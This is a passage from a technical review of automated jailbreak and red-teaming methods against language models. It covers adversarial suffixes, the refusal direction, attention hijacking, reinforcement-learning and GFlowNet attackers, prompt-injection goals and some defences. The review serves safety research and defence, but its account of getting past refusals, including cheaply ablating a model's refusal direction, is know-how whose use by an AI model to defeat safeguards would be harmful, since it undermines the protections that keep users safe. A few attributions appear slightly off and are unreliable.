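Without a filter, AutoDAN's success rate was about eight percentage points below the comparison attack's, but adding the filter did not reduce it. AutoDAN's suffixes are more predictable than human-written text, so lowering the filter's threshold doesn't help much. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

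AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when each method used only Vicuna-7B. After passing the provider's content filters, AutoDAN succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 28.9% to GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and 0% for GCG. These figures are probably too high, because success was judged only by the absence of refusal phrases. In a separate check of 200 GPT-4 replies, phrase matching gave a success rate of 23.5%, while human readers judged 10.5% of the replies successful.

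On Llama 2, AutoDAN had to give up much of its readability. With the attack weighted heavily enough to succeed on 35.0% of new requests, the average perplexity was 769. With less weight on the attack, perplexity fell to around 200 and success to about 11%. GCG managed 11.7% in the same test. (GPT-4 was the judge here.)

For a single request, AutoDAN usually reached its best result within 50 tokens, or about 200 steps, and took about as long as GCG for the same number of steps. It was slower than GCG for many requests at once because, unlike GCG, it doesn't add them gradually.

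Zhu and colleagues gave AutoDAN no examples of human jailbreaks, but it rediscovered several familiar techniques. Some suffixes moved the request into a fictional setting, a foreign language or a piece of code, and others added many detailed instructions about format. At least some of the strangeness of gradient attacks therefore comes from the objective, since a gradient search that must produce fluent text can find the same techniques as a person. The text still rambles, because low perplexity only means that each token follows plausibly from the ones before.

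An attacker model can also learn to write likely text if its reward includes likelihood. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to steer online conversations so that another copy would continue them with unsafe text. For an attack a in conversation s, followed by reply y, the reward was

R = α U(y) + ζ U(a, y) + γ log p(a | s) / length(a)

where U is a safety classifier's score for how unsafe the text is. The last term is γ times minus the log of the attack's perplexity. The attacker wrote two attacks for the same conversation, the reward ranked them, and training made the better one more likely.

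The trained attacker drew unsafe replies 39% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other methods. Its text had a typical perplexity of about 39, compared with about 21 for an untrained copy. Changing γ to lower perplexity also lowered the success rate, so more fluent attacks were again less effective. The same classifier supplied the reward and judged the results, and the comparison used a single training run. The targets were also base models, not trained as chatbots, so the result provides little evidence about getting past refusals. The attacker mostly steered the conversation toward politics, sex or profanity.

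### What happens inside the target

Being able to read a suffix doesn't explain why the target complies, and researchers have had more success explaining the unreadable ones. They look at the target's internal state, a long list of numbers for each token that the model updates layer by layer. Each token's state takes in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting vector, r, the refusal direction. They chose the layer and token position where this vector worked best.

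To test whether it controls refusal, they removed it. If r̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, the edited state is

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). With this edit in every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because these are interventions, they are good evidence that the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it. The direction's meaning is less clear, and Arditi and colleagues say it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

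Their evidence about suffixes is much weaker. They took one suffix that worked on a small model, Qwen 1.8B, and added it to 128 harmful instructions. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, observed with one suffix in one model.

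In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for one request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the assistant's turn begins. When they blocked the route from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally had this effect. Even when they forced the reply to begin with agreement, blocking the route to the closing tokens still stopped most attacks for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore do more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

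They also ran the reverse experiment, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones for the same instructions. When they copied the attention results at the closing tokens from the successful attacks into the failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Together, the two interventions show that this route is necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

To see how strongly a suffix uses the route, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated its share of the attention output at the last token before the reply. If s is the suffix's contribution and y is the total from all tokens, the score is

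(s · y) / (y · y)

With s = (9, 1) and y = (10, 0), the score is 0.9. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of text in the same position, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request's share shrank.

Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, which leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. The pattern held even among attacks that failed, so it isn't just a side effect of success. There is also some causal evidence, because rewarding this kind of attention during the search raised the share of instructions the average suffix worked on from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B.

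These findings suggest that the suffix crowds out the request at the closing tokens, which keeps activation along the refusal direction low, so the model answers. Interventions support the first and last steps. The evidence that crowding out the request lowers this activation still comes mostly from the single suffix on Qwen.

The refusal direction can't be the whole explanation either. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaced GCG's usual loss with one that directly suppresses the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B. Their most effective version eliminated refusal phrases from 91% of replies, but a judge found harmful content in only 1%. Removing the direction by editing the model's internal state produced harmful content in 62% of replies. The suffix may have suppressed the direction less completely than the edit did, or it may also have garbled the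 request.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Cakar and colleagues also built a faster version of GCG, and its success rate fell from 58% on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to zero on one with 12 billion. If suffixes work on larger models, they may work differently. The effect can also vary between small models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it studied.

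### What a developer can repair

Gradient attacks are therefore only partly uninterpretable. Nobody can read a GCG suffix, but researchers can identify the mechanism it uses inside the target model and block it. AutoDAN's suffixes are readable, but their mechanism hasn't been pinned down in this way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the suffixes with fictional or foreign-language settings work because safety training didn't cover such settings, and that those with exacting instructions make the model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety rules. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test either by changing the target model.

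A developer who can read an attack can respond to it without knowing the mechanism. If pupils keep using pirates to get the homework helper to swear, its developer can write training examples that use sailors, parrots and angry chefs, and train the model to decline. This only helps if the developer has correctly guessed what the examples have in common. The developer can also train on thousands of GCG suffixes, but can't tell from reading one which others to include.

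Knowing the mechanism allows a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the string. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the closing tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. They did this for every prompt, without checking for an attack. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

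This repair should also work on new suffixes that rely on the same attention mechanism. The team used existing suffixes, however, and an attacker who knew about the repair could search for one that spreads its influence more evenly. The repair may be less effective against hand-written jailbreaks, which rely less on this mechanism. It also leaves the underlying weakness in place, since nobody has explained why these tokens attract so much attention or why safety training did not block the mechanism.

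Attackers can use the same knowledge. Arditi and colleagues found that anyone with a model's weights can permanently remove its refusal direction without using a suffix, and that doing so for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing.

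## From DeepMind's 2022 attacker to OpenAI's 2024 attacker: rewarding success and then variety

Unlike GCG, a reinforcement-learning attacker starts as a language model that already writes fluent text, and training only changes which fluent text it is likely to produce. People can therefore read its attacks, but the hard part has been getting it to write more than one kind of attack.

### DeepMind's attacker of 2022

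Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions that would make another reply offensively. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, wrote the questions, and the target was a chatbot based on the same model. A much smaller version of Gopher classified the replies as offensive or not. The team had trained it on conversations where paid testers tried to provoke chatbots, and it agreed with human labels about 85% of the time.

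These experiments are now history. The chatbot's good manners came from a written prompt, whereas developers now put their models through extensive safety training. The success rates are still useful for comparing the four ways in which the team generated questions:

- **Zero-shot generation:** Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone. The team collected 500,000 different questions this way.
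- **Few-shot generation:** The prompt also included five of those questions as examples. If r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, the chance of choosing a question as an example was proportional to exp(10r). A question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
- **Supervised learning:** The team trained the attacker to imitate the zero-shot questions that had worked.
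- **Reinforcement learning:** Starting from the supervised attacker, training rewarded each new question with −log(1 − r). This comes to 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the attacker gained a lot by making the judge nearly certain.

The reinforcement-learning version also had a KL penalty, which lowers the attacker's reward the further it moves from the language model it started as. The team weighted this penalty by α and the reward for success by 1 − α.

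| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (self-BLEU) | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42 | 71% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44 | 67% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 50 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 52 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84 | 23% |
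| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 49 | 69% |

With the strongest penalty, the trained attacker did slightly better than the human testers and was almost as varied. With the weakest penalty, its success rate tripled, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

The zero-shot attacker succeeded far less often, but its successes were varied enough to reveal several weaknesses. Perez and colleagues sorted its 18,444 successful questions into 100 clusters and found that the chatbot went along with dubious premises, such as a day without rules or consequences. They suggested adding examples to the chatbot's prompt or training data in which a speaker rejects the premise. They also traced a joke about dyslexic people to 546 copies in the training data. Readable attacks helped the researchers diagnose these problems and suggest fixes, but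 this depended on having a varied collection.

The zero-shot attacker was also easy to redirect. When the team changed the first line of the list to ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one. The reinforcement-learning attacker would have needed a new reward and another round of training.

### Why rewarding success narrows the attacker

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) defines as the tendency of policies to concentrate on a single solution. A policy is the probability distribution from which the attacker draws its attacks. The attacker's weights, θ, determine the probability π(x) of each attack x. After trying an attack and receiving a reward R(x), training changes the weights by

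Δθ = η (R(x) − b) ∇ log π(x)

Here η is the step size and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make x more likely. The update therefore makes an attack more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. This method, called the policy gradient, uses the same identity as the REINFORCE attack of Geisler and colleagues, but it adjusts the attacker's weights instead of the tokens of a prompt.

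An update also affects attacks that resemble the one just tried. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) compared the gradients for different correct solutions to the same maths problems. Making one solution more likely tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, while the probability of solutions that used other methods changed little or fell. If attacks behave the same way, rewarding the foul-mouthed pirate attack also makes the parrot attack more likely, and training favours some techniques over others as well as some wordings.

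Suppose an attacker has three techniques for making the homework helper swear. It can put the swearing into a character's mouth, which works 90% of the time, ask for a history of rude words, which works 60% of the time, or beg, which works 30% of the time. It starts by using them for 20%, 50% and 30% of its attacks, so its average success rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 57%

Characters do 33 percentage points better than this average, history does 3 points better and begging does 27 points worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that, in a simple model of training, the push on each option equals its current share multiplied by its advantage over the average. The pushes are 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.066 for characters, 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 for history and 0.3 × (−0.27) = −0.081 for begging.

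At first, training increases the use of both history and characters. But the average rises as begging disappears, and once it passes 60%, history is below average and starts to decline too. Eventually every attack uses characters. The training is working correctly, because any attack that used another technique would lower the average.

Multiplying by the current share also favours techniques that are already common. Suppose two techniques work equally well and a third works less well. The two better ones have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger update, so its lead grows. If all three worked equally well, every advantage would be zero and only sampling luck would favour one over another.

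Sinha and colleagues conclude that the objective causes the narrowing and that more exploration only delays it. To correct this, they divide each reward by the option's current share, so that each option's final share is proportional to its reward.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes the objective in another way. If π₀ is the starting policy and β is the penalty's weight, training maximises

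average reward − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one. This gives

R(x) − β (log(π(x) / π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

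where λ is a constant that keeps the total at one. Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(R(x) / β)

Each technique's final share is therefore its starting share multiplied by an exponential in its reward, then scaled so that the shares add up to 100%. With β = 0.1, the products for the three techniques are 0.2 × e⁹ ≈ 1,621, 0.5 × e⁶ ≈ 202 and 0.3 × e³ ≈ 6. Dividing each by their total gives final shares of about 89%, 11% and 0.3%.

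| Penalty weight β | Characters | History | Begging | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 22% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.3% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to β. Characters succeed 30 percentage points more often than history, which multiplies their relative share by about 20 when β is 0.1 and by about 400 when β is 0.05. Perez and colleagues saw a similarly sharp change when they lowered α from 0.4 to 0.35.

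*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option that starts with some probability keeps some. Each option does keep some, but it can be too little to help a tester. At a share of 0.3%, begging would appear less than once, on average, in 200 attacks. Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty, a large enough gap in reward puts nearly all the probability on one option. In their maths experiments, training eventually collapsed with or without a KL penalty, and accuracy fell abruptly.

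A KL penalty also preserves the starting model's preferences, which may not be varied. If two techniques work equally well and the starting model uses them in a ratio of 99 to 1, the optimal policy keeps that ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the policy that maximizes the objective is commonly concentrated when rewards are equal, and also when the penalty is weak. A technique that the starting model never uses stays unused, however well it would work.

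*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety declined continuously without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. In the example, setting β = 1 keeps all three techniques in regular use but raises success by only four percentage points.

### Curiosity as a reward

Neither success nor the KL penalty gives an attacker any reason to try something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added reasons of two kinds. For an attack x that draws a reply y, their method maximises the average of

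R(y) − β KL − λ log π(x) + B_words(x) + B_meaning(x)

where R is a classifier's score for how toxic the reply is. The term −λ log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks that the current attacker was unlikely to write. The last two terms are novelty rewards. B_words falls as an attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and B_meaning falls as its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, gets closer to theirs.

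Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards depend on a record of past attacks. An attacker that kept choosing at random among the same fifty attacks would still earn the entropy bonus, but its novelty rewards would be low because it had written them all before.

The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. In one test, it added a few words to the opening of a film review so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. In two others, it wrote instructions for models trained to follow them, including Dolly, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The curiosity-driven attacker succeeded as often as the ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker on film reviews and more often on instructions, and its successful attacks were more varied overall. Seeking novelty probably helped with instructions because toxic replies were harder to find there.

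Hong and colleagues also tested simpler remedies on the film reviews. Raising the KL penalty increased variety but reduced success. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, produced less variety than the novelty rewards. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording. Combining all three rewards gave the most variety.

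In the published examples from the test on Dolly, seven of the ordinary attacker's nine prompts are the same racist question, apart from capital letters. The curiosity-driven attacker's nine prompts are all different, but five ask for sexual content. The team chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the pattern was, only that an attacker can earn novelty rewards by rewording and still return to one theme.

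Llama 2 7B Chat had produced no toxic replies in Meta's own test, but the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labelled toxic. The classifier seems to have mislabelled several of the printed replies. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply that politely told the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and 51% to one that called college football unsafe and not a real activity. Neither reply is toxic in any ordinary sense, so the attacker seems to have found weaknesses in the classifier at least some of the time.

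The same problem affects a comparison with people. Sixteen of the researchers and their colleagues spent five minutes each trying to provoke Llama 2, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that the classifier rated above 50% for toxicity. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for automation. But the attacker had far more attempts and had learned from the classifier's scores, while the people were just trying to get toxic replies.

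The method also needs careful tuning, since novelty rewards that are too large can outweigh the reward for success. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout but warn that the right weights may depend on the model and task.

### OpenAI's attacker of 2024

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work in two. An ordinary language model comes up with a varied list of goals, and a trained attacker learns to achieve them. The system works as follows:

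1. **Generate goals.** For prompt injections, the team showed GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asked for 200 more that were all different. Each goal comes with a criterion for success. For instance, the goal "persuade the user to do daily exercise" has the criterion "urges daily exercise". For jailbreaks, a language model extracted goals and criteria from a collection of requests that human red-teamers had written.
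2. **Turn each criterion into a reward.** A language model reads the target's reply and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes". For jailbreaks, the system averages this with the score from OpenAI's general moderation model.
3. **Give the attacker a starting point.** Its prompt contains the goal and a simple example attack, which usually doesn't work. The attacker earns more if its first attack stays close to the example. Since the examples differ from goal to goal, this helps to keep the attacks different too.
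4. **Ask for more attacks on the same goal.** The attacker learns whether its last attack succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, then tries again. In training it gets five attempts per goal.
5. **Reward each new attempt for differing in style from the earlier ones.**

Even with varied goals, attacks on different topics could use the same technique. For example, the team noticed two attacks with different harmful aims that both asked for a satirical opinion piece. The last two steps address this weakness.

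To measure style, the system removes the topic from each attack's embedding. It takes the embeddings of the example attacks in a training batch and treats the directions they span as the topic. If P is the projection onto those directions and φ(p) is the embedding of attack p, then

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

Arditi and colleagues used the same operation to remove the refusal direction from a model's internal state, but here it removes many directions at once. The reward for the latest attack, p_T, depends on the most similar earlier attempt:

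R_div = 1 − max over t < T of sim(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T))

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and the first represented the topic. A request for a swearing pirate might be (10, 1, 0) and a request for a history of rude words (10, 0, 1). Their similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, because both are about swearing. Without the first number, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. Attempts at the same goal always share a topic, so comparing full embeddings would hide most of the difference that the reward is meant to encourage.

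The system then multiplies the rewards:

R = R_success × R_example × R_div × R_length

R_example applies only to the first attempt and R_div only to later ones. Because the rewards are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for failing on one measure by doing well on another. An attack that always works but exactly repeats an earlier one would score 0.5 if success and difference were averaged, but scores 0 when they are multiplied. R_length penalises long attacks because the team found that the attacker could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text.

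### How much variety the 2024 attacker gained

The target in both tests was GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks.

In the prompt-injection test, the attacker tried to make the target do something irrelevant to the user's request, such as add a link or answer an unrelated question. The team trained the attacker on injections hidden in web pages, then tested it with new goals on injections hidden in the output of software tools. In the jailbreak test, the team used 654 new goals and counted an attack as successful if the moderation model scored the reply above 0.5. The team trained each attacker three times and gave it ten attempts per goal.

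The table averages over all ten attempts. Style variety is the average distance between attacks after removing the topic, so higher is more varied.

| Attacker | Injection success | Injection style variety | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.05 |
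| Curiosity-driven | not tested | not tested | 69% | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attempt in training | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for any difference | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

The second and third attackers are versions of Perez's and Hong's earlier methods. They don't appear in the injection test because they need one judge that works for every goal. Adding a link may be right for one user and wrong for another, so no such judge exists. Generating a separate reward for each goal made it possible to train an attacker on injections, which was one of the main benefits of this approach.

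The first two rows fit OpenAI's complaint from the same year that automated attackers either repeat themselves or write novel attacks that don't work. The full method falls between these extremes. On jailbreaks, it was nearly ten times as varied in style as the attacker rewarded for success alone, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Beutel and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, which seems generous. When only the best attempt at each goal counts, both the success-only attacker and the multi-attempt attackers reached 100%, so that measure would have hidden the whole difference between them.

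The comparison with curiosity is less reliable. The curiosity attacker's jailbreak success varied widely between runs, with a reported error of ±42 percentage points. The team used the weights that Hong and colleagues recommended, though the right weights may depend on the task. It also compared new attacks only with those from the last ten training batches, not with all earlier ones.

When the team used a different judge, which checked whether each jailbreak reply met the criterion for its own goal, the single-attempt attacker's success rate fell from 89% to 15%, and the multi-attempt attackers' rate fell to 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke anything the moderation model would flag and had largely ignored the goals, so varying the goals produced much less variety than intended. In a separate set of single runs, goal-specific rewards alone did little to increase jailbreak variety,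 while rewarding similarity to the example attack increased it considerably.

This problem doesn't affect the injection test, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success, but the printed injections suggest another limit. The single-attempt attacker wrote nearly the same text on its tenth try as on its first. The attacker rewarded for style changed its phrasing and added slang and cheerful sign-offs, but for one goal after another it still asked the target to put the unwanted material at the start of its answer. Removing the topic from an embedding leaves both tone and technique, and tone is easier to change.

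The attacker also could not adapt its injections to their surroundings. The published version of its prompt includes the goal and an example attack, but not the web page or the user's request. The injections did transfer to a new setting in the test on software tools, which is useful, but the attacker could not write different injections for a recipe and a bank statement.

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Results varied considerably between runs and were sensitive to reward design. Researchers have no agreed measure of variety or realism, and the team thought the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their scores. Training also didn't reward attempts for helping later ones, so it gave the attacker no incentive to plan ahead. Because automated judges supplied both the rewards and the results, an attacker could score well by fooling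 the judge instead of defeating the target. The team saw anecdotal signs that narrower yes-or-no questions reduce this risk, but they consider the problem unsolved.

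## GFlowNet attackers: sampling attacks in proportion to their success

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attack with the highest reward, and novelty rewards counteract this only if someone tunes them well. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. Against the homework helper, where characters work 90% of the time, history 60% and begging 30%, an attacker that did this would use them for 50%, 33% and 17% of its attacks.

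Researchers first used GFlowNets for problems such as drug discovery, where a model assembles molecules from building blocks and chemists want many promising candidates. An attacker assembles a prompt from tokens in much the same way.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Most GFlowNet attackers use a loss that Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Trajectory balance*. For text, it is

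L(x) = (log [Z π(x) / R(x)])²

Here x is an attack, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes it, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. R(x) is the attack's reward, which must be positive. Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. That total can't be computed directly, so Z is learned during training along with the attacker's weights.

If the loss is zero for every possible attack, then π(x) = R(x)/Z for all of them. Since the probabilities add up to one, Z must equal the total reward over all attacks, and the attacker samples exactly in proportion to reward.

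Suppose each of the three techniques were a single attack whose reward is its success rate. The total reward would be 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. The last two columns show the logarithm inside the loss at the start of training, first with this total and then with an estimate that is too low.

| Technique | Reward | Starting share | Log term if Z = 1.8 | Log term if Z = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.9 | 20% | −0.92 | −2.01 |
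| History | 0.6 | 50% | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Begging | 0.3 | 30% | +0.59 | −0.51 |

A negative number means the attack is too rare for its reward, so training makes it more likely. With the correct total, training raises the share of characters and lowers the other two until all three numbers reach zero. With the low estimate, all three attacks seem too rare, so training reinforces whichever one the attacker happens to write. These errors would cancel out over a very large number of fresh attacks, but a training batch may contain only a dozen.

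Noisy rewards cause a similar problem. The judge scores only a few of the target's possible replies, so the same attack can get different scores each time. Because the loss uses the logarithm of the score, a score that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 disturbs training as much as one that varies between 0.45 and 0.9.

### Bringing GFlowNets to red-teaming

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the method to red-teaming in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They defined the reward as

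R(x) = exp(average of log p(toxic) / β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

where p(toxic) is the judge's probability that a reply is toxic, averaged in logarithms over five replies. The starting model's probability of writing the attack, π₀(x), keeps the text fluent. The constants β and γ set the weight of each part, and the team used β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

With these settings, the ideal attacker is the same as under a KL penalty, if the reward in that formula is the logarithm of the judge's score. Dividing this logarithm by β = 0.1 raises the score to the tenth power. If the three techniques always scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the attacker started with the shares in the table, it would end up using characters for about 96% of its attacks and history for 4%. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore doesn't guarantee much variety, because the variety depends on how steeply the reward rises with the score.

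The main difference from earlier attackers is in how the attacker learns. The policy gradient relies on attacks that the current attacker has just written, whereas the trajectory-balance loss works on attacks from any source. The attacker can therefore keep learning from a store of earlier attacks, called a replay buffer, which is useful when successes are rare. Lee and colleagues trained their attacker in two stages:

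1. **Search.** They first trained GPT-2 to imitate 3,003 toxic requests, then trained it further with the GFlowNet loss. About half of the attacks in this training came from the replay buffer, and the attacker wrote the rest, sometimes at a higher or lower temperature. The team collected every attack that was fluent enough and scored above 0.7 for toxicity.
2. **Retraining.** They went back to the model from before the GFlowNet training and trained it to imitate the collected attacks, giving each one equal weight.

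Retraining in the second stage makes the method less sensitive to β and γ, which are hard to balance. In one example, a short request and a longer one had almost the same toxicity score, but their log probabilities under the starting model were −26 and −83. A gap that large outweighs any difference in how well the attacks work. Retraining avoids this problem because it treats every collected attack alike, but as a result the finished attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward.

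The team tested the method on five targets, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and then tried on other models without further training.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
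| GFlowNet, search only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The ordinary attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time, so each of its figures in effect reflects one prompt. That prompt worked on Mistral but failed on the other nine models tested. The GFlowNet attacker's prompts worked at least some of the time on all ten. In a separate test, 65% of prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B also worked on GPT-4o.

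The curiosity-driven attacker's scores of zero may be partly due to the choice of judge and settings, since Hong and colleagues had reported some success against Llama 2 with the same method.

Against Llama 2, the search took about 42 hours and retraining took another two, compared with 127 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning and 103 hours for the curiosity-driven method. Lee and colleagues could also adapt the attacker to a new target without repeating the search, by scoring the stored attacks on the new target and retraining on those that worked.

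The search is also easy to spread across many processors. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) had several copies of the attacker write prompts while another processor trained the attacker on them. They also replaced the learned Z with an estimate from each batch. With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, training took 1.7 hours on four processors instead of 11.9 hours on one. Going from four processors to 64 raised the success rate from 94.5% to 97.6% and the average distance between attacks from 0.42 to 0.49, but total processor time rose from about 7 hours to 186. The original single-processor version reached 0.65 on distance, so the extra computing didn't fully restore the variety.

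### Active Attacks: removing the easy successes

A GFlowNet attacker can still get stuck producing the first kind of successful attack it finds. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) prints six prompts from an attacker trained with Lee's method, and all six are about finding out where someone lives or is staying. Once the replay buffer is full of successful prompts about addresses, training does little to push the attacker toward other topics.

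Their solution is to change the target during training:

1. Train the attacker for a fixed number of steps and save its successful attacks.
2. Have the target write a refusal to each saved attack, then train it on these refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer.
4. Repeat against the updated target, where the old attacks no longer earn much reward.

If the homework helper's attacker first finds attacks involving pirates, the developer trains the helper to refuse them. A new attacker then has to find a different kind of attack. After about five rounds, the variety of attacks stops increasing. Yun and colleagues then retrain the attacker on the successful attacks from all the rounds, so that it isn't limited to the most recent ones.

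To compare two attackers, the researchers trained a separate defender on 1,024 attacks from each attacker, then tested each defender on the other attacker's attacks. The table shows averages over four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Earlier method | Active Attacks succeeding against a defender trained on the earlier method | Earlier method succeeding against a defender trained on Active Attacks |
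|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 48.5% | 0.7% |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 28.1% | 0.2% |

Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks improves on GFlowNets from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times. Both figures come from one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The GFlowNet's attacks got past the Active Attacks defender 0.07% of the time, and Active Attacks got past the GFlowNet defender 31.28% of the time. The attacker itself did not become 400 times more successful, since against the original, untrained targets Active Attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average, slightly less than the ordinary GFlowNet's 97%.

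The asymmetry appeared on all four targets and is still good evidence that Active Attacks finds weaknesses the other methods miss. Its size is less certain, because results against the GFlowNet defenders varied a lot between the three training runs. The extra rounds of safety training added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes.

### Stable-GFlowNet: doing without the total

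Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, kept the target fixed and made three changes to the training.

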